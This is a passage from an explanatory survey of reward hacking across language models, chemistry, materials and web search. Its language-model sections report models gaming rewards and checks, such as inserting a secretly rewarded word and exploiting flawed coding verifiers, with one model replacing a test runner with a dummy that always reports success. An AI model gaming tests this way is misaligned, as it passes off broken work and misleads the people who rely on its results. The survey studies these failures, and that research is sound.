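Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they took the highest gold score that best-of-n selection reached at any n up to 8,192. This peak grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

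If true quality follows a bell curve, the best of M random answers beats the average by about √(2 log M) standard deviations, and a developer cannot reliably pick out better answers than the comparisons reveal. Limiting KL divergence to K imposes a similar ceiling of √(2K), so the smaller of K and log M limits the gain. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the divergence a developer allows should grow with the logarithm of the data. Doubling the comparisons would then justify only about 0.7 more KL divergence. Extra data also adds little, since √(log M) grows by only 40 percent between 600 and 300,000 comparisons.

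The data support slow growth more firmly than this exact formula. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2 percent of the variation in the peak and log M itself explained 99.0 percent, a difference too small to decide between them. The square root fit better for the larger proxies. All the preferences came from a model, and the team has not yet tested the rule on human preferences or on full policy training.

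Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, revise the square-root rule for KL divergence. They prove that the best possible gain in whatever reward a policy optimises equals the penalty weight times the sum of two KL divergences, one measured from the old policy to the new and one the other way. This reduces to the square root of KL divergence when rewards follow a bell curve, but not in general. In their experiments on safety and summarisation, best-of-n came close to this limit and reinforcement learning fell well short, which agrees with the earlier finding that reinforcement learning spends divergence less efficiently. They also show that the shortfall from using a proxy instead of the gold reward grows exponentially as the proxy's errors increase or the penalty weakens. (With a reward that has a maximum, that growth must level off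 eventually.)

With best-of-n, a developer can cause reward hacking just by sampling more answers from a finished model. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, define a *hacking threshold* as the point beyond which stronger selection lowers true reward while the proxy reward keeps rising. They state a theorem that expected true reward changes direction at most once as n grows, so it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

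The theorem is too broad, because it covers any bounded true reward. Suppose that answers in the top half by proxy score are good, except for those between the 99th and the 99.99th percentile. The highest-scoring of 10 answers is then good about 90 percent of the time, the highest-scoring of 1,000 about 10 percent of the time, and the highest-scoring of 100,000 almost always. The result holds if average true quality changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises, which may well be the usual case. But a measurement that shows quality falling and then recovering is not necessarily wrong.

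Khalaf and colleagues trained small proxies, with 44 million parameters, on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons for their main experiment. In half of the settings, they mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons. Each proxy ranked 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Some runs showed the familiar rise and fall. In others, the proxy's rankings conflicted with the gold model's from the start, and the best policy was not to select at all. In a separate simulation, they made the proxy wrong only about the top 5 percent of 60,000 answers. Even so, a well-tuned softer rule, which sometimes picks a lower-scoring answer, beat ordinary best-of-n by 10 percent from about n = 50.

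### Sudden changes in behaviour

When true quality follows a smooth curve, its gains shrink before the losses begin, which gives a developer some warning. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found that true reward can also fall suddenly, without that warning. They trained agents on nine flawed proxies in four simulated settings (road traffic, a COVID-19 epidemic, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid). They varied the agents' capability, mostly by changing the number of parameters by a factor of between 100 and 10,000. With five of the nine proxies, more capable agents earned less true reward. In four of those five cases the drop was abrupt, which they call a *phase transition*.

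In one case, networks controlled cars joining a motorway from a slip road. The designers wanted short journeys, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Small networks learned to merge the car into the traffic, which slowed the other drivers a little. Larger networks stopped the car on the slip road. This raised the average speed because the many cars already on the motorway didn't have to slow down, but the stopped car made no progress. There is no intermediate behaviour between merging and refusing to merge, so the true reward fell sharply once a network was capable enough to learn to refuse.

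Other forms of capability had similar effects. In Riverraid, with a proxy that gave too little weight to smooth flying, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. In the traffic simulation, finer control over acceleration left the proxy reward about the same but reduced the true reward. The proxies did not look obviously bad beforehand. In most cases, proxy and true reward had a strong positive correlation, even for trained agents, though the correlation was negative in the merging example.

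Some of these results depend on what the researchers counted as the true reward. In the insulin simulation, the proxy was the patient's health risk and the true reward was the cost of treatment. Larger networks gave more insulin and lowered the risk, which Pan and colleagues count as a failure because the extra insulin cost more than it saved in emergency visits. A patient with good insurance might prefer the lower risk. Greater capability can also help. When the proxy rewarded a Riverraid agent for surviving without shooting, larger networks flew better and also scored more points.

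Gao and colleagues, by contrast, found that a larger policy over-optimised no more than a smaller one. A likely explanation is that both of their language models could already write the kinds of answer that the proxy scored too highly, whereas the smaller traffic networks could not learn to hold a car back at the right moment. If so, greater capability matters most when it lets a model learn a new exploit.

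### Why some exploits are learned and others are not

Training may never find an exploit, even one that would bring a high reward, because reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the policy does. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes a way to study this with little compute, by planting an exploit and watching it spread. The company trained Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model, to write short texts, and added a bonus to the reward whenever a text contained a chosen word. The prompts never mentioned the bonus.

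In the first experiment the model wrote stories about an ancient forest. Each word had its own training run of 100 steps.

| Rewarded word | Stories containing it before training | Steps until half the stories contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |

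The word spreads slowly at first and then suddenly because the training algorithm compares each text with the average of its group. A group in which every text or no text contains the word therefore provides no training signal about it. If a share p of the texts contain the word, the variance of the bonus is proportional to p(1 − p), which is close to zero when p is small and largest when p is one half. In the runs that rewarded "silver", this variance peaked within two steps of the word taking over.

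The side effects of rewarding a word also seem to depend on how much else in the story has to change to include it. "Copper" fitted easily into forest stories, where it could describe a key or the colour of leaves, and rewarding it barely affected other words. Rewarding "Tuesday" changed the kind of story the model told, and "iron" became 20 percentage points more common and "seven" 12 points more common.

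Prime Intellect concludes that training will find any exploit, however rare, and that rarer ones just take longer. The experiment supports this only for exploits that appear in at least about one text in 600. With 128 texts per step, "Tuesday" would appear about once every five steps even before any learning. An exploit that appears in one text in a million would turn up about once every 7,800 steps, so most training runs would end before there was an instance of it to reinforce.

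The second set of experiments varied the difficulty of the honest task. The model had to write about a topic such as exercise while meeting up to nine checkable requirements, for example using no commas and writing exactly five sentences. Using the word "silver" earned the secret bonus. When the model got credit only if it met every requirement, it almost never succeeded, and "silver" appeared in half the texts after 38 steps. When only the easiest requirement counted, the model succeeded from the start, and "silver" took 47 steps to become that common. With seven requirements and credit for each one met, the model could improve steadily, and "silver" took 77 steps. Forbidding the letter v, which should have ruled the word out, made the hacking worse because it also made full marks on the honest task harder to reach.

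Prime Intellect's explanation is that the honest task and the bonus compete for the little information each training step carries. While the policy can still make progress on the honest task, most of that information goes into learning it. When progress stops, because the policy has either mastered the task or cannot learn it, only the bonus is left to learn. The company therefore calls reward hacking a "dynamics problem" as well as a matter of badly specified rewards. This is a useful correction, but the comparisons do not hold the specification fixed, because changing how the requirements earn credit also changes the reward. The company also gives only one figure per setting, so a difference of a few steps may be chance. Among the exploits that the specification rewards, the training dynamics determine which ones the policy finds in time.

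*Investigating reward hacking*, by the non-profit research group EleutherAI, reports a case in which the models mostly did not find the available exploits. The group built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Each type had its own flawed verifier, and a secure verifier checked whether the code worked. The problem descriptions contained hints from which a model could in principle work out the flaw. The group then tried many kinds of reinforcement learning on Qwen 3 models, mainly with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The gap between the flawed and secure scores grew about five times more slowly than the reward, and some of that gap came from honest but buggy code that the flawed verifiers let through. The models learned to hack at a useful rate only when the prompt told them to look for exploits.

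In a further experiment, EleutherAI fine-tuned models on examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on 13 others. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B each exploited about 35 percent of the problems. Without that request, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25 percent, but Qwen exploited fewer than 5 percent. Qwen could find exploits but seldom tried to unless asked, so they would rarely come up during training.

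Yudelson and Ivanov got the opposite result with different models in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*. They trained GPT-OSS 120b and Kimi K2.5 on a varied set of exploitable coding tasks without telling them that exploits existed, and both learned to hack reliably. GPT-OSS even replaced the test runner with a dummy that always reported success. Kimi started with a weaker tendency to hack and was harder to train, and it never found an exploit on one family of tasks.

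The model family cannot be the whole explanation, because Qwen 3 models learn to hack in other settings. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) reports 325 training runs on LeetCode programming problems, with two Qwen 3 models and two loopholes, in which hacking often took over. One plausible difference is that with only two loopholes, each successful hack reinforces behaviour that also earns reward on many other problems. With EleutherAI's 26 exploit types, a trick that works on one verifier usually fails on the next.

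How often a policy hacks at the start of training is also an imperfect predictor of when hacking will take over. Deng and colleagues define the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers hack. Some policies that hacked more at the start reached this point later than others that had hardly hacked. Onset came earlier when more answers were sampled per problem and when the problems were ordered from easy to hard. Results also varied between runs with identical set-ups. Deng and colleagues found another ordering of the same problems that allowed training to run almost twice as long before hacking took over.

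The difficulty of the honest task may explain more of the disagreement. In EleutherAI's runs the reward rose much faster than the gap between verifiers, so the models were still making honest progress. Prime Intellect also saw the slowest hacking under that condition. Tests of finished models also link difficulty to hacking. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) gave five models three puzzles at five levels of difficulty, and most hacked more as the puzzles got harder. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found hacking on harder versions of its tasks even in models that never hacked the standard ones.

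The evidence on easy tasks conflicts. Prime Intellect found that a task the model had already mastered encouraged hacking, but in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), an easier set of coding problems made hacking both slower and less common. Doubling the training from 400 to 800 steps did not close the difference, so the easier problems did more than delay the hacking. The different reward schemes probably explain the conflict. Prime Intellect added its bonus to the task reward, so even a perfect text could earn more by including "silver". A coding verifier usually gives full marks to both a correct program and one that cheats. If nine in ten honest attempts already pass, cheating raises the expected score by only a tenth of full marks, compared with nine tenths if one in ten passes.

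## Chemistry: molecules that satisfy the scoring program

Chemists can often measure the true objective directly, but only slowly. A company looking for a drug wants a molecule that binds to a particular protein, dissolves well enough for the body to absorb it, and is practical to manufacture. To test a candidate, someone has to make it first, which can take days or weeks. Training a model requires scores much faster than that. *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* (Narayanan, Bou and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that needed about 1.3 million scores in the last four days of training alone.

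So researchers use a program in place of laboratory tests. To predict binding, they may use a docking program, which fits a three-dimensional model of the molecule into a model of the protein, or a classifier trained on past experiments to recognise active molecules. Learned models can also predict solubility. The usual score for drug-likeness is a formula that compares simple properties, such as weight and number of rings, with those of existing drugs. Scores for ease of synthesis depend on how common a molecule's fragments are in chemical databases and how complicated its structure is.

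### Greasy molecules and large ones

For several years, researchers compared molecule generators by a score called penalised logP:

logP − synthesis difficulty − penalty for rings of more than six atoms.

LogP measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much more readily a substance dissolves in octanol, an oily alcohol, than in water. Synthesis difficulty runs from 1 (easy) to 10 (hard). Optimising against this score produced molecules with many aromatic rings, the flat, stable kind found in benzene. The rings raised logP but made the molecules harder to synthesise. The optimiser then added halogens, such as chlorine, which improved the synthesis score. Halogenated rings are common in chemical databases, so they probably count as easy to make under a score based on common fragments.

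The synthesis term could not prevent this because logP can outgrow it. The standard program for logP adds a fixed contribution for each atom, so the total has no upper limit. Each extra benzene ring adds about 1.7 points, and putting a chlorine atom on a ring adds roughly another 0.7. The synthesis term can subtract at most 9 points more than its minimum, so six extra rings outweigh the worst possible penalty. Drug designers usually try to keep logP below about 5, because greasier molecules tend to dissolve too poorly to be useful.

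Docking scores have a similar weakness. They mostly add up favourable contacts between the atoms of the molecule and those of the protein, and a larger molecule can make more contacts. AutoDock Vina, a widely used docking program, also divides the total by a factor that grows with the number of bonds around which the molecule can rotate. With ten such bonds the factor is about 1.6, which reduces a total of 12 points to 7.6, while a rigid molecule keeps all 12. An optimiser can therefore improve its score with big, rigid clusters of rings, because the score doesn't measure whether a molecule can be made or dissolved.

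### ether0 and its verifiers

The chemistry model that needed all those scores was ether0. FutureHouse, a research organisation in San Francisco, built it from Mistral Small, an open language model with 24 billion parameters. It reasons in English and then answers in SMILES, a notation that writes a molecule as a line of text (ethanol is CCO). FutureHouse chose chemistry partly because many of its problems are much easier to check than to solve.

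*Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* reports 640,730 training problems in its preprint and 577,790 in the NeurIPS proceedings version. The main tasks in the preprint and their verifiers include the following.

| Task | Problems | How the verifier checked an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Make a molecule more or less soluble | 115,977 | A learned model predicted solubility, and code checked the other constraints |
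| Complete a partial molecule | 74,990 | Code checked that the result was a valid molecule |
| Propose a molecule with a given formula and chemical groups | 74,562 | Code counted atoms and looked for the groups |
| Propose a one-step synthesis | 67,252 | A learned model predicted the product, and a catalogue lookup checked the ingredients |
| Predict the product of a reaction | 61,205 | Code compared the answer with the recorded product |
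| Answer multiple-choice questions on properties such as toxicity and smell | about 16,000 | Code compared the choice with the experimental result |

In most of the training, an answer earned a reward of 1 if it had the right format and passed the verifier, and 0 otherwise. The multiple-choice questions covered properties for which no accurate predictor exists. Their answers came from experiments, so there was no predictor to exploit, but each question needed existing measurements, and there were far fewer of these questions.

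A policy can exploit a reward based on counting atoms even when the program counts them correctly. When the task was to propose a molecule with a certain number of oxygen atoms, the policy learned to insert peroxides, in which two oxygen atoms bond to each other. An oxygen atom can slot into an existing bond without changing the count of any other element, so this is an easy way to use up spare oxygens. Many peroxides are unstable, and some explode. On the solubility task, the policy added hydrazines, which contain a nitrogen–nitrogen bond. They raise predicted solubility but are often reactive or toxic.

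Latent Space's *Automating Science*, a podcast with Andrew White of FutureHouse, describes further exploits. When asked for molecules with specific atom counts, the model strung six nitrogen atoms together. White had thought this was impossible until a paper in *Nature* that year reported a six-nitrogen compound under extreme conditions. The model's molecule was still no use to a chemist who wanted something to make, but the case shows that it can be risky for a verifier to rule out structures as impossible.

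On the synthesis task, the model added nitrogen gas to its list of ingredients. Nitrogen is easy to buy and took no part in the reaction, so it could help meet a requirement for purchasable ingredients without contributing to the synthesis. Later the model used acid–base chemistry to move a single atom. Such a step can turn a compound almost identical to the target into the target, which leaves the hard part of the synthesis undone. White eventually built a large catalogue of purchasable compounds, and the final verifier required every starting ingredient to be in it.

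White (2025) describes these "ridiculous" workarounds in an essay. In *links for july*, the blogger ishanjmukherjee summarises the essay and finds it remarkable that a reward for purchasable ingredients worked at all, since the model did begin to propose sensible reactions. To check whether those reactions would work, the verifier relied on a predictor called the Molecular Transformer. In FutureHouse's own test of reaction prediction, the Molecular Transformer named the correct product only 64.1 percent of the time, while ether0 passed 70 percent after about 46,000 training examples. The verifier may have made fewer errors on proposed syntheses, because the two tasks used different reactions, but it could still have accepted many routes that would fail in the lab.

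### Checking every ring and fragment

FutureHouse tried several ways to keep out implausible molecules, including handwritten rules, learned models and a standard drug-likeness score. All of them were open to exploits such as the peroxides and hydrazines. It finally adopted a check that compares a proposed molecule with molecules that chemists have made.

The check extracts the molecule's ring systems and records each atom together with everything up to two bonds away. Every ring system and every one of these neighbourhoods must occur somewhere in FutureHouse's source databases, or the answer gets no reward. The known pieces are stored in a Bloom filter, a compact lookup table that never misses a stored item but occasionally reports a match for something that is not there. The check is conservative and rejects even a good molecule if one of its rings is new. It rejected many answers during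 training on the formula and completion tasks. FutureHouse also applied it when evaluating the finished model, so molecules that failed it did not inflate the reported accuracy.

The policy then produced molecules with too many nitro groups, each a nitrogen atom with two oxygens attached. Nitro groups passed the check because they are common in real chemistry, but drug designers prefer to avoid them. The check tests only whether each piece has occurred before, so it cannot detect when a reasonable piece appears far too often or when familiar pieces are combined in an unhelpful way.

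Narayanan and colleagues responded with a list of unwanted features: nitro groups, peroxides, hydrazines, charged amines, multiple thiol bonds and long saturated carbon chains. The presence of peroxides and hydrazines on this list suggests that the fragment check had not removed them completely. It could hardly do so, because some real molecules contain them. (The malaria drug artemisinin is a peroxide.)

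FutureHouse used its list of unwanted features at two points in training. It trained seven specialist models on different tasks, then trained one general model on their correct answers. For several tasks, it removed answers with unwanted features from that training data, but doing so for molecule completion would have left too few answers. The list was also used to set rewards in the last 50 of the general model's 434 reinforcement learning steps. A wrong answer earned 0, a correct answer with an unwanted feature such as a nitro group earned 1, and a correct answer with none of these features earned 2.

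### From Arabic to Cyrillic

The accuracy verifier checked only the final answer. As the specialists became more accurate, their written reasoning got worse and began to include invented chemical names, stray brackets, irrelevant passages and characters from other writing systems, such as Arabic. The decline was greatest on the tasks of working out a molecule's structure from its systematic name, changing a molecule's solubility and planning syntheses.

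FutureHouse used another language model to grade the reasoning and removed the traces it marked as bad before training the general model. The filtered run had slightly better reasoning and scored a few percentage points higher on the test problems than an otherwise identical run without the filter. But during the next round of reinforcement learning, the model began using Cyrillic characters instead of Arabic ones. FutureHouse then added a simple text search covering more than two dozen scripts and character sets, so that the general model would start reinforcement learning from only English examples.

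The filter removed one script from the examples the model started from, but reinforcement learning did not penalise Arabic or Cyrillic characters. The model was therefore not evading a ban, and its reasoning could drift again into other scripts. It is also unclear whether this was reward hacking, because no one showed that the foreign characters helped the model earn points. They may have been a harmless by-product of training.

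### A dispute over learned predictors

A chemist can see what went wrong with a peroxide, but it is harder to tell when a learned predictor gives an ordinary-looking molecule a high score for a bad reason. Renz and colleagues (2019) designed an experiment to detect this. Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022) reproduced the experiment in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules* and disputed its interpretation.

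Renz and colleagues used public data on three proteins that matter in drug research.

| Protein | Molecules tested | Active molecules |
|---|---|---|
| EGFR | 842 | 40 |
| DRD2 | 842 | 59 |
| JAK2 | 667 | 140 |

They split each dataset into halves with the same proportion of active molecules. They trained a random forest, which is a collection of decision trees, on the first half. The proxy reward was the share of trees that classified a molecule as active. They trained two more forests to supply control scores, which played no part in the optimisation. One was trained on the same half with a different random seed, so it could reveal quirks of the original forest. The other was trained on the second half, so it could also reveal quirks of the data.

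Three optimisers then searched for molecules with a high proxy score: a genetic algorithm that altered and recombined molecules, a neural network that generated SMILES strings and learned from its own best attempts, and a swarm method that searched a numerical map of chemical space. For all three, the proxy score climbed while the control scores lagged well behind and sometimes fell. Renz and colleagues concluded that the optimisers were exploiting features that raised only the first forest's score. They recommended stopping the search when the control scores stop rising, but this means using half the data for the control instead of the predictor.

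Langevin and colleagues, of the drug company Sanofi and the École Normale Supérieure in Paris, pointed out that this conclusion rests on an untested assumption that the forests would agree about high-scoring molecules if no optimiser were involved. To test it, they set aside a tenth of each dataset before training. For EGFR that is only about 84 molecules, of which perhaps four are active, so they expanded the set tenfold with the kind of close variants that medicinal chemists routinely try. They did not need to know whether the variants were active, because they were only comparing the forests' scores.

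The forests already disagreed about ordinary molecules before any optimisation. The EGFR molecules with the highest proxy scores, between 0.5 and 0.6, scored below 0.2 on the forest trained on the other half of the data. Across the three proteins, the average gap between the two scores reached about 0.3 for the top-scoring molecules. An optimiser that found only ordinary molecules with high proxy scores would therefore produce a large gap too.

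Langevin and colleagues then worked out how large a gap to expect. They divided the range of proxy scores into 25 bands and recorded the control scores of the set-aside molecules in each band. At each stage of the optimisation, they drew control scores from the bands matching the optimiser's proxy scores and calculated the range containing 95 percent of them. The optimisers' actual control scores did not drop below this range. Renz and colleagues had also noticed that the optimised molecules resembled the first half of the data more than the second. For EGFR and DRD2, this was equally true of the set-aside molecules with the highest proxy scores.

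This is strong evidence that the gap does not prove the optimisers had found special exploits, but weaker evidence that they had found none. A wide range is easy to stay inside, and for EGFR no set-aside molecule scored above about 0.6, so any molecule that scored higher had nothing to be compared with. Langevin and colleagues accept that some exploitation remains possible.

The two accounts correspond to two variants of Goodhart's law. Renz and colleagues suspected the extremal kind, in which the optimiser leaves the range where the predictor works. Langevin and colleagues showed that the regressional kind, in which choosing the top scorers also selects for noise in the scores, could be enough. With half of the remaining EGFR data, each forest learned from about 18 active molecules, so much of its ranking at the top was probably noise. A second forest with different noise will give the chosen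 molecules lower scores. In both cases the score overstates how promising the molecules are, but the difference affects the remedy, because a better search method cannot fix a predictor that has learned little from its data.

Langevin and colleagues also tried to remove the cause of the problem. For JAK2, they used 200 trees instead of 100 and required at least three molecules in each final branch of a tree instead of one, which makes a forest less sensitive to individual examples. For another protein, ALDH1, they narrowed a dataset of 464 tested molecules to 173 with a shared core, matched similar molecules into pairs, and put one member of each pair in each training half. In both cases, the forests now agreed on the set-aside molecules. When the same three optimisers raised the proxy score, the control scores rose too.

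This shows that optimising a learned predictor need not open up a large gap. It does not isolate the cause, because the researchers also began the search from the set-aside molecules, whereas Renz and colleagues had begun from a random sample of a large database. Another weakness of the ALDH1 design is that two forests trained on near-identical molecules are likely to make the same mistakes, which the control score would then miss.

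Some molecules from the SMILES-writing network had repeated nitrogen-rich rings and long chains with sulphur–sulphur bonds, even though every forest scored them well. Langevin and colleagues called these structures very unlike drugs. They concluded that disagreement between predictors and poor chemistry are largely separate problems, so a good control score cannot replace a check that a molecule makes chemical sense.

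### Staying where the predictor is reliable

Long before reward hacking became a common term, chemists had the concept of an *applicability domain*, the range of molecules on which they expect a model to predict with a given reliability. Yoshizawa, Ishida and colleagues (2025) built this concept into the reward in DyRAMO, the system they describe in *A data-driven generative strategy to avoid reward hacking in multi-objective molecular design*.

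They measured reliability by similarity to the predictor's training data. A program lists the small structural features of two molecules and divides the number they share by the number that occur in either. The result, called Tanimoto similarity, runs from 0 to 1. A molecule is inside the domain if its similarity to at least one training molecule reaches a chosen reliability level. Raising the level makes the predictions more trustworthy but excludes more new kinds of molecules.

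An applicability domain restricts the policy to molecules similar to those the predictor was trained on. This is closer to what the designer needs than a penalty on KL divergence, which limits how far the policy moves from its starting point. A policy could stay near that point and still produce molecules unlike any in the predictor's training data, or move far from it towards molecules that the data covers well.

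The difficulty is that a drug has to satisfy several requirements at once, and each predictor has its own training data. Yoshizawa and colleagues wanted molecules that inhibit EGFR, a target for cancer drugs, survive the body's metabolism and pass through membranes. For each property i, let v be the desirability of the predicted value on a scale from 0 to 1, w its weight, s the similarity to the nearest training molecule and ρ the reliability level. The reward is

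(v₁^w₁ × v₂^w₂ × v₃^w₃)^(1/(w₁ + w₂ + w₃)) if sᵢ ≥ ρᵢ for every property, and 0 otherwise.

With equal weights, desirabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give a reward of 0.71. If the molecule falls just short of any reliability level, the reward is zero, however good its predicted properties are. Multiplying the desirabilities also discourages a policy from sacrificing one property for the others. Values of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.01 have an ordinary average of 0.66, but this formula gives 0.21.

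Someone still has to choose the three levels. If they are too strict, the domains may not overlap at all, and no molecule can earn a reward. If they are too loose, the protection disappears. There is no way to tell in advance which combinations will work, so DyRAMO tries a combination, runs a complete molecular design with it, and rates the outcome by

(geometric mean of the scaled reliability levels) × (average reward of the best 10 percent of molecules).

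Each property has 80 possible levels, which gives 512,000 combinations. DyRAMO tries 10 at random, then chooses another 30 by Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to predict which combination is worth trying next. This search reached a rating of about 0.38, while random choices stayed between 0 and 0.2. The search selected levels of 0.66 for EGFR inhibition, 0.55 for metabolic stability and 0.43 for permeability.

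With these limits, the predicted properties improved and the molecules stayed inside all three domains. Many contained quinazoline, a ring structure typical of known EGFR inhibitors. Without the limits, the predicted properties also improved, but the molecules drifted far from the training data and looked nothing like known inhibitors. Yoshizawa and colleagues call this reward hacking, and they are probably right, though they did not make and test the molecules. A successful inhibitor of a new type would also look unlike the known ones, and the method would exclude it.

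A better test was to withhold known molecules and see whether DyRAMO produced them. After the researchers removed approved EGFR drugs from the predictors' training data, DyRAMO produced one of them, gefitinib. In another test, they removed 777 molecules that were similar across the three datasets, to make the domains harder to bring together. DyRAMO recovered several known inhibitors from among them, which existing laboratory measurements had shown to be potent.

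These successes suggest that the method is good at returning to useful regions that chemists already know, but its value in unfamiliar regions is less clear. Gefitinib could earn a reward only if it was similar to molecules that remained in the training data. The network that generated the candidates had also been trained on about 224,000 entries from ChEMBL, a public database that contains gefitinib, and the researchers describe removing the drugs only from the predictors' data.

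Similarity is also an imperfect guide to reliability. Chemists use the term *activity cliff* for a pair of molecules that look almost the same but differ greatly in their effect. If a molecule forms such a pair with one in the training data, it can be well inside the domain and still get a badly mistaken score. Adding more properties also makes the domains harder to reconcile. When Yoshizawa and colleagues tried 13 properties, they limited DyRAMO to three levels, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and it mostly selected low ones.

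Lawrence, Vani and colleagues (2026), in *PairIT*, use a simpler limit that suits the way chemists often work. Their system at the drug company Genentech starts from a known molecule and proposes small changes to it. When they add reinforcement learning, part of the reward favours similarity to the starting molecule, which limits how far the policy can exploit the property predictor. A random forest supplies the reward and helps to choose the best five candidates. A different kind of model gives the reported scores, which is a useful precaution because it can expose flaws peculiar to the forest. However, both models learned from the same data, so the second may miss errors that come from that data.

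### Crystals that were new only on paper

The same problem has now appeared in the search for new materials. In *Reinforcement Learning on the Discrete Composition Channel of a Crystal Generator*, Prakash, Höllmer and colleagues (2026) trained a model that designs crystals by choosing the elements, the positions of the atoms and the shape of the repeating unit. They wanted materials that were new and stable enough to exist.

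A crystal tends to break down if its atoms could reach a lower energy by separating into other known compounds. The *convex hull* marks the lowest energy that any mixture of known phases can reach at each composition. A crystal far above the hull is unlikely to survive, but one slightly above it may be metastable, meaning that it can persist although something more stable exists. Calculating energies with quantum mechanics is slow, so the researchers used UMA, a learned model that predicts them quickly.

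This evaluator can fail if its energy predictions are wrong or its hull is incomplete. An early version of the reward gave more points the further a structure lay below the hull, without limit. Training moved the policy towards compositions where UMA predicted implausibly low energies and the databases contained almost no competing phases. The researchers then capped the stability reward, so that a structure earned no extra reward for being below the hull. They also penalised any structure more than 0.1 electronvolts per atom below it, because such a value almost certainly meant that UMA had failed. They excluded a structure from the training calculation if the databases held fewer than 12 nearby reference phases.

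In another exploit, the policy took a single element, such as magnesium, and packed its atoms in a different arrangement. The result had an energy close to that of ordinary magnesium, so it counted as metastable. It matched no structure in the reference data, so it also counted as unique and new. LeMat-GenBench, a public benchmark for crystal generators, accepts such structures too. The policy's success rate on the benchmark rose from 13.4 percent before reinforcement learning to 37.6 percent after it, but 53.5 percent of the successes were repackings of single elements. Without them, the rate was about 17.5 percent.

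The researchers gave single-element structures the lowest basic reward, −1. Dropping them from the calculation, as the researchers did with other poorly referenced structures, would not have been enough. The training algorithm makes structures that score below their group's average less likely, so it would never have penalised a dropped structure. As training made poor compounds less likely, some of their probability could have moved to single-element structures.

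With all the guards in place, 45.5 percent of the model's 2,500 structures passed the benchmark, and only 4 of the 1,138 successes were single elements. When Prakash and colleagues instead picked the best of many samples from the original model, only 7.7 percent passed, mostly because the most stable candidates were already known. When they used reinforcement learning that could not change the choice of elements, 9.8 percent passed, so most of the gain came from learning which elements to combine.

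Nearly a quarter of the successes still depended on hulls with few reference phases. With these excluded, training still raised the success rate from about 10.5 to 34.8 percent. But it did not increase the number of structures that were fully stable as well as unique and new. The original model produced 8 of them and the trained model 7, whereas picking the best of many samples produced 72. This is probably because the reward gave little incentive to reach full stability. Moving a structure from 0.1 electronvolts per atom above the hull down to the hull itself earned only 0.1 points, while being both unique and new earned a full point.

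The researchers checked 67 structures with density functional theory, a standard quantum-mechanical method, and the results agreed with UMA's on 63. Most of the gain therefore probably did not come from errors in UMA's predictions. The check is not fully independent, because models like UMA are trained on density functional calculations. White said on Latent Space that he considers the method overrated because the impurities and internal boundaries of real catalysts are too complicated for it. The calculations support the predicted energies of these crystals, but only laboratory work can show whether the crystals can be made.

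## Search: ranking pages and training models that look things up

When researchers optimise molecules, only the optimiser tries to raise the score. In search, the owners of web pages also try to raise it, because they profit from a high position and can alter their pages to get one. A search engine should put the most helpful pages first, but its operators cannot ask every searcher what helped, so they estimate helpfulness mainly from links to pages and clicks on results.

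### Links and clicks as votes

Early search engines ranked a page mainly by the words on it, and site owners responded by repeating popular words. In 1998 Larry Page and Sergey Brin, then graduate students at Stanford, proposed PageRank, which treats each link as a vote and gives more weight to votes from pages that score well themselves. With N pages on the web, the score of page p is

PR(p) = 0.15/N + 0.85 × (the sum of PR(q)/L(q) over every page q that links to p),

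where L(q) is the number of links on page q. A page therefore passes on most of its score, in equal parts, to the pages it links to. This works well while people link to pages because they find them useful.

Page, Brin and their co-authors expected personalised versions of PageRank to be almost immune to commercial manipulation, because a page would need a link from an important page or from many unimportant ones. But unimportant pages turned out to be easy to make. A page that nobody links to scores 0.15/N, which we can call one unit. If a spammer creates 1,000 such pages and links them all to a shop, the shop's score rises to 851 units, about 128 times the web's average. If the shop also links back to all 1,000 pages, much of the score it passes on returns to it, raising its score to about 3,070 units, or 460 times the average. Google has long demoted sites that use such *link farms*, notably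 with a 2012 update called Penguin, so link sellers now try to make their links look natural.

Clicks at least come from searchers instead of site owners. Google vice-president Pandu Nayak testified in 2023, in the US government's antitrust case against the company, that its Navboost ranking system uses 13 months of users' clicks. But people mostly click on what they see first. When Joachims and colleagues secretly swapped Google's top two results in a 2005 study, students still clicked more often on whichever came first.

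Suppose 70 percent of searchers look at the first result and 10 percent look at the fifth. A page in first place that appeals to 30 percent of those who look at its listing gets clicks from 21 percent of searchers, while a page in fifth place that appeals to 60 percent gets clicks from only 6 percent. An engine that learned from raw clicks would keep the less appealing page on top, where it would collect still more clicks. The usual correction divides the clicks by the chance that anyone looked, which engineers can estimate by shuffling a few results at random. This recovers the true figures of 30 and 60 percent. It also makes a click in fifth place count seven times as much as a click in first place, so fake clicks have more effect on results further down the page. Even corrected clicks measure only whether the title and summary appealed to searchers, not whether the page helped them.

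This adversarial variant of Goodhart's law makes a ranking worse over time even if the engine never changes. A searcher sees about ten results, so ten pages built to suit the formula can fill the first screen, though the formula may still be accurate for almost every page that existed when engineers tested it.

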